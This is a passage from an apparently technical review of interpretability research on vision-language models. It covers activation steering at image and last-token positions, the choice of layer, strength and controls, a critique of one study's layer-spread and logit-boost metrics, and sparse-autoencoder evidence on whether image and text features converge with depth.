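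Kaduri and colleagues also tested how much information the question tokens hold. After the model had processed an image with a request to describe it, they asked new yes-or-no questions and let the model use only part of the stored activations. With just the tokens of the original request, it answered 61.0% correctly, compared with 84.8% with the full image and 50% for guessing. Adding the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention raised this to 81.5%. Most of the detail was still in the image tokens, though a small number of them was enough to answer the questions almost as well as with the full image.

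Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, looked more closely at how the last token uses an object's image tokens. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B specific questions about 100 photographs, such as what is on the bed, started the answer with "It is a", and checked the next word. They then stopped the last token from using the tokens of the object and its immediate surroundings, in a window of about ten layers at a time.

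| Layers with the route blocked | Correct answers that remain |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100% |
| 5–14 | 99% |
| 11–20 | 90% |
| 15–24 | 82% |
| 21–31 | 89% |
| All layers | 67% |

The largest loss comes from layers 15 to 24, all after the point where zeroing the image tokens stopped affecting coherence. Even the last third of the decoder contributes. An intervention that changes one answer in ten or one in five could easily leave the average coherence score unchanged. But two thirds of the answers survive when this route is blocked at every layer, so much of the information must arrive indirectly, through the question or other image tokens. With only 100 photographs, differences of a few points between windows mean little.

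### Later work on the same question

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that image information flows directly only to the final token and to the role tokens, which mark whose turn it is in the conversation. These tokens first receive the meaning of the question, and certain attention heads then bring in the relevant image information. This differs from the finding that image information moves into the words of the question. The difference may be partly due to the prompts, since "Describe the image" requires information about the whole image, while a specific question makes most of it irrelevant.

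*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) controls access to the image separately for question and answer positions and measures the change in accuracy. It also notes that in longer conversations, if an earlier turn had full access to the image, its stored activations still contain visual information after the experimenter blocks access for the current question. Similarly, a steering vector added only after the first question would leave information about the original image in that question's activations.

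Attention weights are a poor substitute for these interventions. In InternVL2-76B, the answer's words attend most to the image tokens in the first five layers, yet blocking the early layers does little harm. *HiViS* (2025), a paper on speeding up text generation in VLMs, reports a similar sharp drop in attention to image tokens after the first layers. Anyone who chose a steering layer by where this drop ends would conclude that the image tokens stop mattering much earlier than they do.

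Theodoridis and colleagues' driving-scene experiments, on smaller and newer models, fit the same pattern. Changing the image tokens was enough at layer 1, but at layer 27 the researchers also changed the last token. They did not measure how much worse the layer 27 edits would have been without changing the last token.

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

There is little reason to wait for a deep layer to steer an object's identity. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) finds that the vision encoder has already organised image tokens by meaning when they enter the decoder, whereas text tokens acquire meaning gradually over the layers. An early edit also has more layers in which to spread to the text.

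Some concepts become readable only in later layers, as the lit blinker did in the driving scenes. For these, a reasonable first layer to try is the earliest one where a probe on the image tokens performs well without using the last token. In Qwen3-VL, steering after the third decoder layer is also safer, because the model adds more image features to the image tokens up to that point.

The last layer where steering the image tokens works differs between models, so it has to be measured. One way is to replace all the image tokens at a given layer with that layer's average image token and count how many answers about the image change. If almost none do, adding a vector to the image tokens at that layer will not help either. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) describes a finer test for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. It removes all the image tokens at a layer except one and measures how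 much that token changes the probability of the correct answer. This shows which tokens still matter at each layer.

Steering every image token, as Rajaram and colleagues did, is simple but may be more than the edit needs. Neo and colleagues replaced selected tokens at LLaVA-1.5's input with an average token computed over many ImageNet images, which keeps the vectors at a normal size. When they replaced the tokens of a small object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of 576, the object disappeared from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues made a similar replacement in three VLMs and also found that the information needed to name or locate an object lies mostly in the object's own tokens. Replacing those tokens hurt localisation more than naming. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) uses the same kind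 of replacement, with an equal number of random tokens as the control, to study questions about how two objects are arranged.

Editing the tokens that cover the dog should therefore usually be enough to turn it into a cat without changing the beach. In InternVL models, this means editing the dog's tokens in both the detailed tiles and the thumbnail. To add a dog to an empty beach, the experimenter has to choose a region or edit the whole image, because no tokens cover a dog yet.

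*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) offers a way to avoid choosing tokens by hand. It takes the part of each token's vector that lies along the source concept and moves it to the target concept. With $\hat{v}_A$ and $\hat{v}_B$ as directions of length 1, this amounts to

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + (h_t^\top \hat{v}_A)\,(\hat{v}_B - \hat{v}_A).$$

The stronger a token's "dog" component, the more the token changes, and tokens without one stay the same. The method has no global strength to tune. The source concept must be in the image, so the method can replace things but not add them. It also depends on $\hat{v}_A$ being specific to the source. If sand also has a component along the "dog" direction, the beach will change too.

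### Choosing the strength

The size of a steering step depends on both $\alpha$ and the length of the vector. A difference in means has a natural scale, because $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to the distance between the two class means. For this reason, *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of text models, keeps such vectors at their original length. Probe weights have no such scale, so it is best to scale them to a fraction of the typical length of an image token's activation vector at the chosen layer.

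That typical length has to be measured at each layer. In *HiViS*, image tokens have larger activations than text tokens in the early layers, and the two are roughly equal by the last layers. Adding a vector of length 10 can therefore have a much larger effect at one layer than at another. The median is better than the mean here because a few background tokens in many vision encoders have unusually large activations.

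From there, one increases the strength until the answers change and stops at the smallest value that works reliably. Theodoridis and colleagues used the smallest successful strength for their published examples. A higher strength can produce incoherent text, or a description of a basketball player in a yellow top with no mention of a lemon. To estimate a success rate, one should choose the strength on one set of images and measure the rate on another, which avoids the inflated rates of the driving-scene study.

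### A random vector for comparison

Any large enough change to the image tokens will alter the model's answers, so an experiment also needs a control vector that carries no concept. The usual choice is a random vector with entries drawn from a normal distribution, rescaled to the length of the steering vector and added to the same tokens at the same layer and strength. *Steering Awareness* also matches lengths when it compares methods of finding a direction, so that a difference in effect reflects the direction and not the size of the edit. In a study by Rajaram and colleagues, differences between class means steered far better than random vectors.

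About twenty random vectors give an idea of the range of effects, which a single vector can't show. A probe needs more than one set of shuffled labels for the same reason. The same judge should score the control and steered answers, and both the coherence and class scores should be reported, because a random vector may reduce coherence without moving the answer towards any class.

A random vector is also a weak control. It is nearly perpendicular to every direction the model uses, so it may have little effect. A stricter control is the difference between two unrelated classes, scaled to the same length. If a "hay to pizza" vector produces pizza and a "violin to bus" vector of equal length does not, the effect is specific to pizza and not just the result of pushing the activations in any meaningful direction.

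## Steering at the last token, by kind of concept

Steering at the image tokens weakens in later layers. But the model predicts the next word from its activations at the last token, so adding the steering vector there can work even after the final layer.

Deng and colleagues used such edits to compare four kinds of concept: entities such as an apple, visual styles, emotions, and abstract concepts such as justice.

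### What the edit changes at each depth

After the last layer, the effect is easy to calculate. Leaving out the final normalisation, adding $\alpha v$ to the last token's vector raises the score $z_y$ of a word $y$ by $\alpha\,\gamma(y)^\top v$. If $v$ is a difference in means from the same position, then

$$\gamma(y)^\top v = \bar{z}_y^{\text{ with}} - \bar{z}_y^{\text{ without}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit therefore gives each word the extra score it has, on average, when the concept is in the image. For a dog, this raises the score of "dog" and probably those of "puppy" and "leash".

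In one task, the last token held the location to look at in earlier decoder layers and the letter to write in later ones. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside, say, the star. The last token was the colon after "Answer". They copied its vector from one run into a second run with a different picture and question, one layer at a time. When they copied at layers up to 20 of 36, the second run kept its own answer in at least 99.6% of cases. At layers 23 to 29, it gave the letter in its own picture at the location the first run had been asked about. From layer 30 on, it gave the first run's letter in at least 95% of cases. Steering adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so these layer boundaries may differ for steering.

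How long an edit at the last token lasts also depends on the layer. Later positions cannot use the final layer's output, so editing that output changes only the next word. To bring a fish into the third sentence of a description, the experimenter has to repeat the edit as the model writes. Deng and colleagues' formula does not show whether they repeated the edit, but their late-layer results are hard to explain unless they did.

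### Four kinds of concept in six models

Deng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, and Gemma3-4B and 27B. For each concept, they took the last token's activations on 100 pairs of images and calculated the difference in means at every layer. They then added each difference, at strength 1, to the layer it came from while the model described another image. The paper describes all the images as pairs, but only the first two kinds of concept have true counterfactuals.

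| Kind | Images with the concept | Images without it | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Photographs containing an object | The same photographs with the object edited out | "Describe the image concisely." |
| Visual style | Stylised versions of images | The originals | "Describe the style of the image." |
| Emotion | Images that evoke, say, fear | Images that evoke contentment | "Describe the emotional atmosphere of the image." |
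| Abstract concept | Stock photographs for a word such as "peace" | Stock photographs for its opposite, "war" | "Describe the deep meaning of the image." |

The "peace" vector may thus include doves and quiet landscapes, minus battlefields.

The study uses three measures:

- *Success rate* is the share of steered descriptions in which GPT-4o finds the target concept or closely related words.
- *Semantic similarity* is the cosine similarity between the description and the target concept, calculated with Sentence-BERT, a network that turns sentences into vectors.
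- *Logit boost* is $B_y = e^{z_y^{\text{steered}} - z_y^{\text{base}}}$, the factor by which steering multiplies the target word's exponentiated score.

For each measure, Deng and colleagues report the peak, which is the value at the best layer, and an index of how evenly the effect spreads over the layers. The index is $1 - G$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality best known from income statistics. For the values $s_1, \dots, s_L$ at $L$ layers with mean $\bar{s}$,

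$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |s_i - s_j|}{2L^2\,\bar{s}}.$$

An index of 1 means every layer works equally well. If only one layer works, the index is $1/L$, or about 0.03 for a 34-layer model. Some published values are even lower, so the published index probably uses a corrected version of $G$.

The table gives averages over the six models, with the range of peak success in brackets.

| Kind | Peak success | Spread of success | Spread of similarity | Spread of logit boost |
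|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.754 (0.556–0.900) | 0.341 | 0.052 | 0.899 |
| Entity | 0.587 (0.395–0.647) | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.932 |
| Visual style | 0.257 (0.118–0.562) | 0.338 | 0.053 | 0.965 |
| Abstract concept | 0.253 (0.160–0.360) | 0.429 | 0.038 | 0.942 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models represent emotions in easily separable subspaces and lack dedicated subspaces for abstract concepts. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that the prompts differ. When asked about the emotional atmosphere, the model writes emotion words even without steering, so the vector only has to change which ones. But the model wouldn't normally mention a fish when asked for a concise description of a fruit bowl.

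The success rates also lack a baseline. The judge could count a description as a success even when the unsteered description already contained the concept, and the study reports no results for random vectors.

Taking every vector from the same token position may also affect the ranking. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compared vectors taken from different prompt tokens in text models. Steering towards moods succeeded about 73% of the time with vectors from the marker that opens the speaker's header, and 99% with vectors from the marker that closes it. So a low score for abstract concepts could mean that the last token is a poor place to take their vectors from.

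### Where each kind peaks

To see which layers work best, Deng and colleagues found the layer with the highest semantic similarity for each sample. In the two Gemma3 models, emotions peaked mostly in the middle layers and abstract concepts in the late ones. Visual styles peaked throughout the network. Entities peaked in the middle and again at the end, at layers 19 and 33 (the 4B model has 34 layers). Models of the same family had similar patterns, but the families differed.

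The researchers looked for a difference between the entities that peak at layer 19 and those that peak at layer 33, but neither the words nor the concept vectors formed separate groups. They then plotted each group's average similarity at every layer and took the difference between the curves as proof that the two peaks were not noise. But sorting entities by their best layer produces such a difference even with random scores. A second set of test images would show whether the same entities peak at the same layers again.

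### Is entity knowledge local and abstract knowledge spread out?

Deng and colleagues' main conclusion is that models store entities in a few specific layers and abstract concepts across the whole network. This conclusion rests on the spread of success across layers, which is 0.071 for entities and 0.429 for abstract concepts. The other two measures show almost no such difference, since every kind of concept looks concentrated by similarity and spread out by logit boost. The peak layers suggest the opposite of the conclusion, because the peaks for abstract concepts cluster in late layers while those for entities fall in two separate regions.

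The index also rises when many descriptions pass the judge without steering. Suppose steering works at only one of 34 layers. If 50% of descriptions pass at that layer and none pass elsewhere, the index is 0.03. If 15% pass without steering and that layer raises the rate to 25%, the index is 0.98. Descriptions of an image's "deep meaning" may well mention hope or peace without steering, while few descriptions mention a fish by chance.

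The results for visual style fit this explanation. The three models with the lowest peak success have the three highest spreads, and the two with the highest peak success have the two lowest spreads. Subtracting the unsteered success rate at every layer before calculating the index would show whether the explanation is correct.

Deng and colleagues also argue that larger models confine entities, styles and emotions to fewer layers and use their extra depth to spread out abstract concepts. They suggest this may explain the advanced abilities of large models. Two model families allow a comparison between sizes.

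| Kind | Qwen3-VL, 8B → 32B: peak success | Qwen3-VL, 8B → 32B: spread | Gemma3, 4B → 27B: peak success | Gemma3, 4B → 27B: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 0.610 → 0.647 | 0.089 → 0.083 | 0.596 → 0.639 | 0.012 → 0.099 |
| Visual style | 0.291 → 0.562 | 0.164 → 0.157 | 0.154 → 0.200 | 0.523 → 0.443 |
| Emotion | 0.556 → 0.673 | 0.525 → 0.272 | 0.900 → 0.873 | 0.306 → 0.314 |
| Abstract concept | 0.174 → 0.160 | 0.299 → 0.411 | 0.304 → 0.360 | 0.307 → 0.410 |

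The spread for abstract concepts rises with model size in both families, but in Qwen3-VL their peak success falls slightly, so the wider spread did not make them easier to steer. In Gemma3, the spread for entities rises about eightfold, contrary to the claim that larger models confine entities more tightly. Results also differ more between families than between sizes. Gemma3-4B, the smallest model, has almost twice the peak success of Qwen3-VL-32B on abstract concepts, and LLaVA-OneVision, with 8 billion parameters, has the widest spread of all, 0.732. Two pairs of models are also too few to support a scaling law.

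### Why a huge logit boost need not produce the word

In Gemma3-4B, entity vectors had a peak logit boost of $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ and succeeded 59.6% of the time. Emotion vectors had a boost of about a million but succeeded 90.0% of the time. Abstract-concept vectors lowered the target word's score even at the best layer, where the boost was 0.000092, yet 30.4% of descriptions counted as successes.

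The main problem is that the boost compares a word only with itself. What matters for the output is the word's probability, which steering changes by the factor

$$\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)} = \frac{B_y}{\sum_s p(s)\,B_s}.$$

The denominator is the average boost over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the original probabilities. If every word's score rises by 50, every boost is $5 \times 10^{21}$ and the probabilities stay the same. A large boost for "fish" is informative only if the boosts for likely alternatives are much smaller. Averaging across samples also exaggerates the boosts, because they grow exponentially with the score change and a few extreme samples out of 5,000 can determine the mean.

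Even a real gain in probability may not last as the steering strength increases. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analysed difference-in-means steering in a simplified language model. As the strength grows, the probability of most words related to the target rises, peaks and then falls. Only the words that the vector favours most keep gaining, and they eventually take nearly all the probability. The researchers observed the predicted patterns in eleven language models.

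Deng and colleagues found something similar when they raised the strength from 1 to 5. Steering still worked well at middle layers, but success collapsed at the last layers, where boosts exceeded $10^{25}$. They suspect the model got stuck repeating itself. Semantic similarity kept rising, perhaps because text that repeats "fish" is very similar to the concept of fish.

The word also has to fit its position in the sentence. A description usually opens with something like "The image shows", so steering can greatly raise the score of "fish" at the first position without making it a plausible first word. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports a related mismatch in text models, where some features strongly affected a probe's output but had less effect on the text the model wrote.

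Deng and colleagues also steered on blank white images and on random noise. White images had the highest logit boost but the lowest success rate. Noise had a smaller boost, but steering succeeded more often on it, and most often on ordinary scenes. The researchers suggest that the decoder checks a concept against the image and suppresses it when there is no visual evidence, whereas it can misread noise as an object. They did not test for such a check. A simpler possibility is that a model has little to write about when it describes a blank image, so a steered concept such as a fish is hard to fit into the description.

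### Subtracting a concept

In *reverse steering*, the experimenter subtracts the vector while the model looks at an image that does contain the concept:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha v.$$

When Deng and colleagues did this with entities, the models mentioned them much less often, especially after edits in deeper layers. At the same time, the logit boost of the suppressed word rose to between $10^6$ and $10^8$. They interpret this rise as compensation, in which cross-attention layers keep supplying visual evidence for the object and the model attends more strongly to the image to recover what the edit removed.

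But the models they tested follow LLaVA's design and have no such cross-attention layers. A modified version of the explanation could still hold, because ordinary attention heads in later layers can take information from the image tokens, or from text tokens that have already received it.

This works less well for the deepest edits, after which few or no attention heads remain. Subtracting the vector after the last layer should lower the object's score on average, by the same calculation that showed adding it raises the score. The rise after subtraction may therefore be a side effect of the final normalisation or a shift shared by many words. Neither would show up in the logit boost of a single word. Comparing the object's score with those of competing words would test this.

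Deng and colleagues also conclude that the models need the vector in order to name the object. Subtracting the vector cannot establish this, because it pushes the activation in the opposite direction instead of just removing the concept. A fairer test would erase the vector's direction and use random directions as a control.

### Auxiliary lines in geometry

Some geometry problems become easy once you draw an extra line, such as a diagonal or a parallel. Deng and colleagues built an "auxiliary line" vector from problem diagrams with and without such lines, then added it while models worked on problems.

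The vector raised the scores of words for relations, such as "parallel" and "perpendicular", but tended to lower those of words for actions, such as "connect" and "extend". In the three models the researchers tested for problem-solving, the share of answers that explicitly constructed a line never exceeded 15.3%. Accuracy hardly changed, rising 1.6% in the best model, Gemma3-27B. They conclude that models recognise auxiliary lines as visual features but do not use them as steps towards a solution.

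The vector may be too crude to support this conclusion. Each problem needs its own line, and averaging over many diagrams removes the information about where to draw it, leaving roughly "this diagram has extra lines". Detecting such lines shouldn't lead a model to write "connect A and C", because the line is already there. A better test would be to give the models the completed diagrams and see whether they solve more problems. If they do, the models can use auxiliary lines, and the vector failed to convey them.

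### In the image, or about to be said?

The most serious doubt about last-token steering is over what the vector represents. When a model is given an image of a dog and asked to describe it, the last token may contain information that the image shows a dog and also a tendency to write "dog", and the difference in means includes both.

Researchers who interpret text models already distinguish features that represent a concept from features that promote the word for it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instructs a language model to label a feature with the concept itself, or with "say" and the concept if the feature responds just before the concept appears. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured a similar difference in SAE features of Gemma-2. Features in the first half of the network mostly reflected words in the input, while those in the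 last third mostly promoted words in the output and were more effective for steering. We would therefore expect late-layer success at the last token from a vector that promotes words.

Deng and colleagues offer a faithfulness score as evidence that their vectors represent the concepts themselves. It divides the change in the target word's score caused by steering by the change caused by the real concept in the image:

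$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i \left[ z_y(x_i^-;\, h + \alpha v) - z_y(x_i^-) \right]}{\sum_i \left[ z_y(x_i^+) - z_y(x_i^-) \right]}.$$

Here $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the images with and without the concept. The scores range from 0.78 to 0.98. But after the last layer, ignoring normalisation, $\rho$ is exactly 1 at strength 1 for any concept, because the vector is by construction the average difference between the two sets of images. A high $\rho$ is therefore compatible with a vector that only promotes words, as is their finding that each emotion vector mainly raises words for its own emotion.

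In their sample descriptions, steering towards "fish" on a photograph of fruit made the model describe a glass containing what appeared to be a fish, and steering towards "flower" made it describe the bell of a brass instrument as a metallic bloom. These examples look more convincing, but a push towards the word alone could have the same result, because a language model can build a sensible sentence around almost any word.

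Edits at the image tokens avoid much of this ambiguity because the model writes no words there. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) added emotion vectors to the image tokens of face photographs, about two thirds of the way through the decoder. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the log-probability of the target emotion by 4.96 and lowered the log-probability of the other five emotions by 1.43 on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Steering changed the predicted emotion in 47% of photographs but the predicted gender in only 2%. The anger and fear vectors also shifted the model's judgement of a scene from safe towards dangerous, although neither answer names an emotion.

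A comparable experiment at the last token would build two vectors:

- *Saying without seeing.* Use photographs without a dog and ask which animal barks or which animal meows. The difference between the two sets of activations represents the answer "dog" with no dog in the image.
- *Seeing without saying.* Use counterfactual pairs with and without a dog and ask about the weather. The difference represents a dog in the image that the answer won't mention.

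The experimenter would then add each vector, and an ordinary one from description prompts, to the model's activations as it processes photographs without a dog. The test question should have an answer that depends on whether a dog is present but doesn't require the word "dog", such as whether someone allergic to pets could sit there. The experimenter should make the edit only once, at a middle layer on the last token of the prompt, so that it does not directly affect every later word. If the ordinary vector makes the model write "dog" in descriptions but doesn't change its answer about the allergy, the vector mainly makes the word "dog" more likely.

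Two controls are necessary. A vector might make "yes" more likely whatever the question, so the experimenter should also ask unrelated yes-or-no questions, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) did when adding concept vectors to the text processing of Claude Opus 4.1. Asking in a second language, as de Senneville and colleagues did, would separate the concept from the English word. Gandikota and colleagues showed that this separation is possible inside Qwen3-VL-8B. They took the outputs of 32 image-reading attention heads from a run in one language and copied them into a run in another. The model then named the first run's shape in the second run's language 82.0% of the time. But a planned answer can also be independent of language, so only the allergy question tests whether the model treats the dog as part of the scene.

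The "seeing without saying" vector may be very weak. If attention heads bring mainly what the question asks for to the last token, that token would hold little information about the dog when the question is about the weather. In that case, an experimenter who wants to change the scene itself would have to edit the image tokens.

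## Whether image and text features converge in deeper layers

The direction that separates photographs of dogs from other photographs may be unrelated to the direction the decoder uses for the word "dog". Rajaram and colleagues concluded that LLaVA-NeXT represents images and text quite differently, but that the two share more features in deeper layers. Later studies find this trend in some models but not others, and the result depends heavily on what counts as a shared feature.

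### Testing a probe on the other modality

The ImageNet probes provide almost no evidence about whether image and text features converge, because researchers trained and tested them only on images. They would score just as well if the decoder kept its image features in a part of activation space that it never uses for text.

One can test for convergence by training a probe on one kind of input and applying it unchanged to the other. For a decoder, one would average each photograph's image-token activations at one layer and train a probe on these averages to tell classes apart, such as dogs and cats. One would then test the probe on activations from the same layer as the decoder processes sentences about those classes without any image. Accuracy well above chance would mean that some of the directions that separate dogs from cats in photographs also separate them in text. Training on the sentences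 and testing on the photographs gives a second estimate.

Low accuracy would be harder to interpret. The probe gives class $k$ the score $w_k^\top x + b_k$. If text activations differ from image activations of the same class by a constant vector $m$, the score of class $k$ changes by $w_k^\top m$. This change is the same for every sentence but differs between classes, so the probe might assign every sentence to one class, even though the difference between "cat" and "dog" activations is identical in images and text. Subtracting each modality's average activation before the test removes this problem.

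An arXiv search in October 2026 found no such test of object classes in a VLM's decoder, though one may exist. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) ran the same kind of test on vision encoders. These accept only pixels, so the "text" was pictures of words. They paired photographs from 143 object classes with images of the class names in various fonts, sizes and backgrounds. At each layer, they trained a logistic regression on one kind of image, tested it on the other, and averaged the chance-corrected accuracy over both directions.

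In a CLIP encoder with about a billion parameters, probes began to recognise objects in photographs about 40% of the way through the network and words about 60% of the way through. Transfer between the two rose noticeably only in the last tenth of the network. Probes also recognised both objects and words in DINO and MAE, two encoders of similar size that had learned from images without captions, but transfer stayed near chance at every layer. A 7-billion-parameter DINO model, trained on four times as many images, did show transfer in its deep layers, so captions are not necessary for transfer.

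To test whether CLIP matched the shapes of letters instead of meanings, Karki and colleagues compared each photograph with the correct word and a near-identical wrong one, such as "horse" and "house". The photograph was about equally similar to both words in early layers, but increasingly more similar to the correct one in the deepest layers.

Karki and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how these results carry over to complete VLMs. A decoder receives image vectors that have already passed through an encoder, and it takes text as word embeddings, not pixels. Late convergence inside CLIP therefore doesn't predict whether images and text would converge in a decoder, or at which layer.

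### Five meanings of "more multimodal"

Research on decoders relies on other measures. The claim that features become more multimodal with depth means something different under each.

| Measure | What the claim means |
|---|---|
| Probe transfer | A probe trained on images works better on text in deeper layers |
| Ratings of SAE features or neurons | A larger share of them respond to the same concept in images and text |
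| Reconstruction by a text SAE | Directions learned from text rebuild the image tokens with less error and fewer active entries |
| Labels of text features | The text features that an image activates most strongly have labels that fit the image more often |
| Logit lens | More image tokens have a fitting word among their highest-scoring vocabulary entries |

A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, text directions might reconstruct an image token accurately even though their labels are unrelated to the picture.

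### SAEs for images and text together

Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of LLaVA-NeXT 7B at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of 32. The activations came from ShareGPT4V, which contains 1.2 million captioned images. Because the features an SAE learns depend strongly on its training data, they used a balanced mix of image and text tokens. Each SAE was trained on 1.5 billion tokens and had about 32,000 directions, eight times the dimension of the residual stream, of which only five on average were active for any token.

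An SAE with so few active entries may discard information that the model needs. To check, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the effect on next-word prediction for held-out captions. If $L$ is the prediction loss, the share of it that the SAE recovers is

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than setting the activations to zero. Rajaram and colleagues describe the results as fairly competitive with those of SAEs for text-only models.

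They also tested the altered model on three sets of questions about images. Replacing only the image tokens lowered accuracy slightly. Replacing all tokens lowered it almost to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. They suspect that the SAEs, trained mainly on captions, could not handle the text of multiple-choice questions.

The good result for image tokens is weaker evidence of accurate reconstruction at deep layers. In the ablation experiment, zeroing these tokens after layer 12 hardly affected the fluency of LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions. If the decoder uses little information from them by layer 20 or 24, even a poor reconstruction there would do little harm. The recovered loss would also be less informative, because the two losses in its denominator would be almost equal. The check at layer 8 is therefore the most informative one for images.

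### Rating features by hand

To find multimodal features, the researchers sorted each feature's activations into ten levels of strength, separately for images and text. A rater looked at examples from these levels and described what the feature responded to in each modality, or marked it as uninterpretable. A feature counted as multimodal if the rater judged that the two descriptions matched. The researchers applied the same procedure to neurons, the individual units of the network.

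Raters found SAE features slightly easier to interpret than neurons. They labelled a larger share of both as multimodal in deeper layers, but this increase is shown in a plot and the paper's text gives no percentages. Far more neurons than SAE features responded only to text.

The sample size is also unclear. According to the appendix, the researchers sampled 25 SAE features and 50 neurons from the five layers, for a total of 250. But the total would be 375 if these numbers apply to each layer, or 75 if they cover all five layers together.

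Even under the more generous reading, 25 features per layer give only a rough estimate. If half of them are multimodal, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 20 percentage points, and two layers would have to differ by about 28 points to rule out chance. A steady rise over five layers, in both features and neurons, is better evidence than a difference between any two layers, but the size of the rise is still uncertain.

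The text side of the ratings may contain image information too. If the model processed each caption after its image, as it would in normal use, attention heads could copy visual content into the caption's tokens. A feature for photographs of dogs might then respond to a caption because the photograph came before it, even if the word "dog" alone would not activate it. In LLaVA models, much of this copying happens in the early and middle layers, so it could produce a rise in multimodal features across those layers. Running the captions without their images would rule this out.

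SAEs can also make shared content look specific to one modality. The sparsity penalty favors rebuilding an activation from few entries, so an SAE may learn separate entries for "dog in a photograph" and "dog in a text", even where both activations contain the same "dog" direction. Raters would then count two single-modality features. The ratings also ignore how often and how strongly each feature is active, so a few shared features could carry most of the image content in a layer where raters found few of them.

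### Rebuilding a class vector from 20 features

The same SAEs supplied the 20 directions that together steered about as well as a full class vector. To find them, Rajaram and colleagues searched for a short combination of SAE directions that points the same way as the steering vector $v$:

$$\hat v = D(c \odot z), \qquad \min_{c,\,z}\ \bigl[\,1 - \cos(v, \hat v)\,\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\lVert z \rVert_0.$$

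Here $c$ holds the weights of the SAE's directions $D$, and $z$ is a mask that switches most of them off. The last term penalises the expected number that remain. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer directions in the combination and usually makes it less accurate.

Fewer than 100 features were enough for a good approximation. Random vectors needed more, and neurons were worse building blocks than SAE features.

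The researchers also altered pixels with adversarial noise until the model predicted a different class. The resulting change in activations usually involved hundreds of SAE features, and those that changed most seemed random. The short combinations therefore reflect something about how ordinary photographs of two classes differ.

Knowing how many of the 20 features also respond to text would help determine whether image and text features converge. The published analysis covers only their responses to images, so the SAEs might have rebuilt the vectors entirely from image-only features.

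Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared the two modalities more directly, at a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5. They asked the model to define a concept, such as a clock, and recorded the most active 1% of SAE features. They then asked it to describe a photograph of a clock and recorded the most active features during its answer. The two sets overlapped for nearly every class they examined. But the second set comes from the words of the model's answer, not from the image tokens, so part of the overlap may be between two texts about clocks. Olson and colleagues call the result preliminary, and because it covers only one layer, it can't show whether the features converge with depth.

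### A language model that never trained on images

A decoder trained on images may develop new features for them. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, ruled this out by freezing both the CLIP encoder and the language model, Gemma-2-2b-it, and training only a linear projector between them. The language model therefore kept exactly the features it had learned from text, and the researchers could analyse it with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on text for every layer. The resulting VLM still did about as well on benchmarks as the first LLaVA.

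If $v_i^{\,l}$ is image token $i$ at layer $l$, $N$ is the number of image tokens and $K$ the number of entries in the SAE, the two numerical measures are

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert v_i^{\,l} - \mathrm{SAE}_l(v_i^{\,l}) \rVert_2^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\text{active entries for } v_i^{\,l}).$$

A low $E_l$ means that text features can reconstruct the image tokens. A low $S_l$ means that only a few of these features are needed, as is usual for text. For comparison, the researchers gave the model a text-only prompt describing the relevant image content.

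The third measure uses existing labels for the text features. The researchers discarded features that were active on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the original text data, since such features rarely have a clear meaning. They then took the three strongest remaining features across all image tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of those features' labels strongly matched something in the image.

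All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, text features reconstructed the image tokens poorly, too many features were active, and the feature labels matched the images less often. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the projector's output does not match the representations in the early layers, and that the model gradually converts it into text features.

Vector length could explain part of the trend in the first two measures. If an image token and its reconstruction both double in length, $E_l$ quadruples even though their directions stay the same. A longer vector also pushes more SAE entries above their activation thresholds, which raises $S_l$. If image tokens have unusually large activations only in early layers, as in *HiViS*, both measures would improve with depth without any change in direction. Dividing the error by the squared length of the vector would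 correct for this.

Length has much less influence on which three features are strongest, so the labels are independent evidence that something about the content changes. But a success requires only one fitting label among the three, on any of the 256 image tokens, so a high success rate doesn't mean most image tokens have become readable. A lenient judge may also accept broad labels that would fit many pictures. Having the judge compare each set of labels with a different image would show how often that happens.

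### Gemma converges, Llama does not

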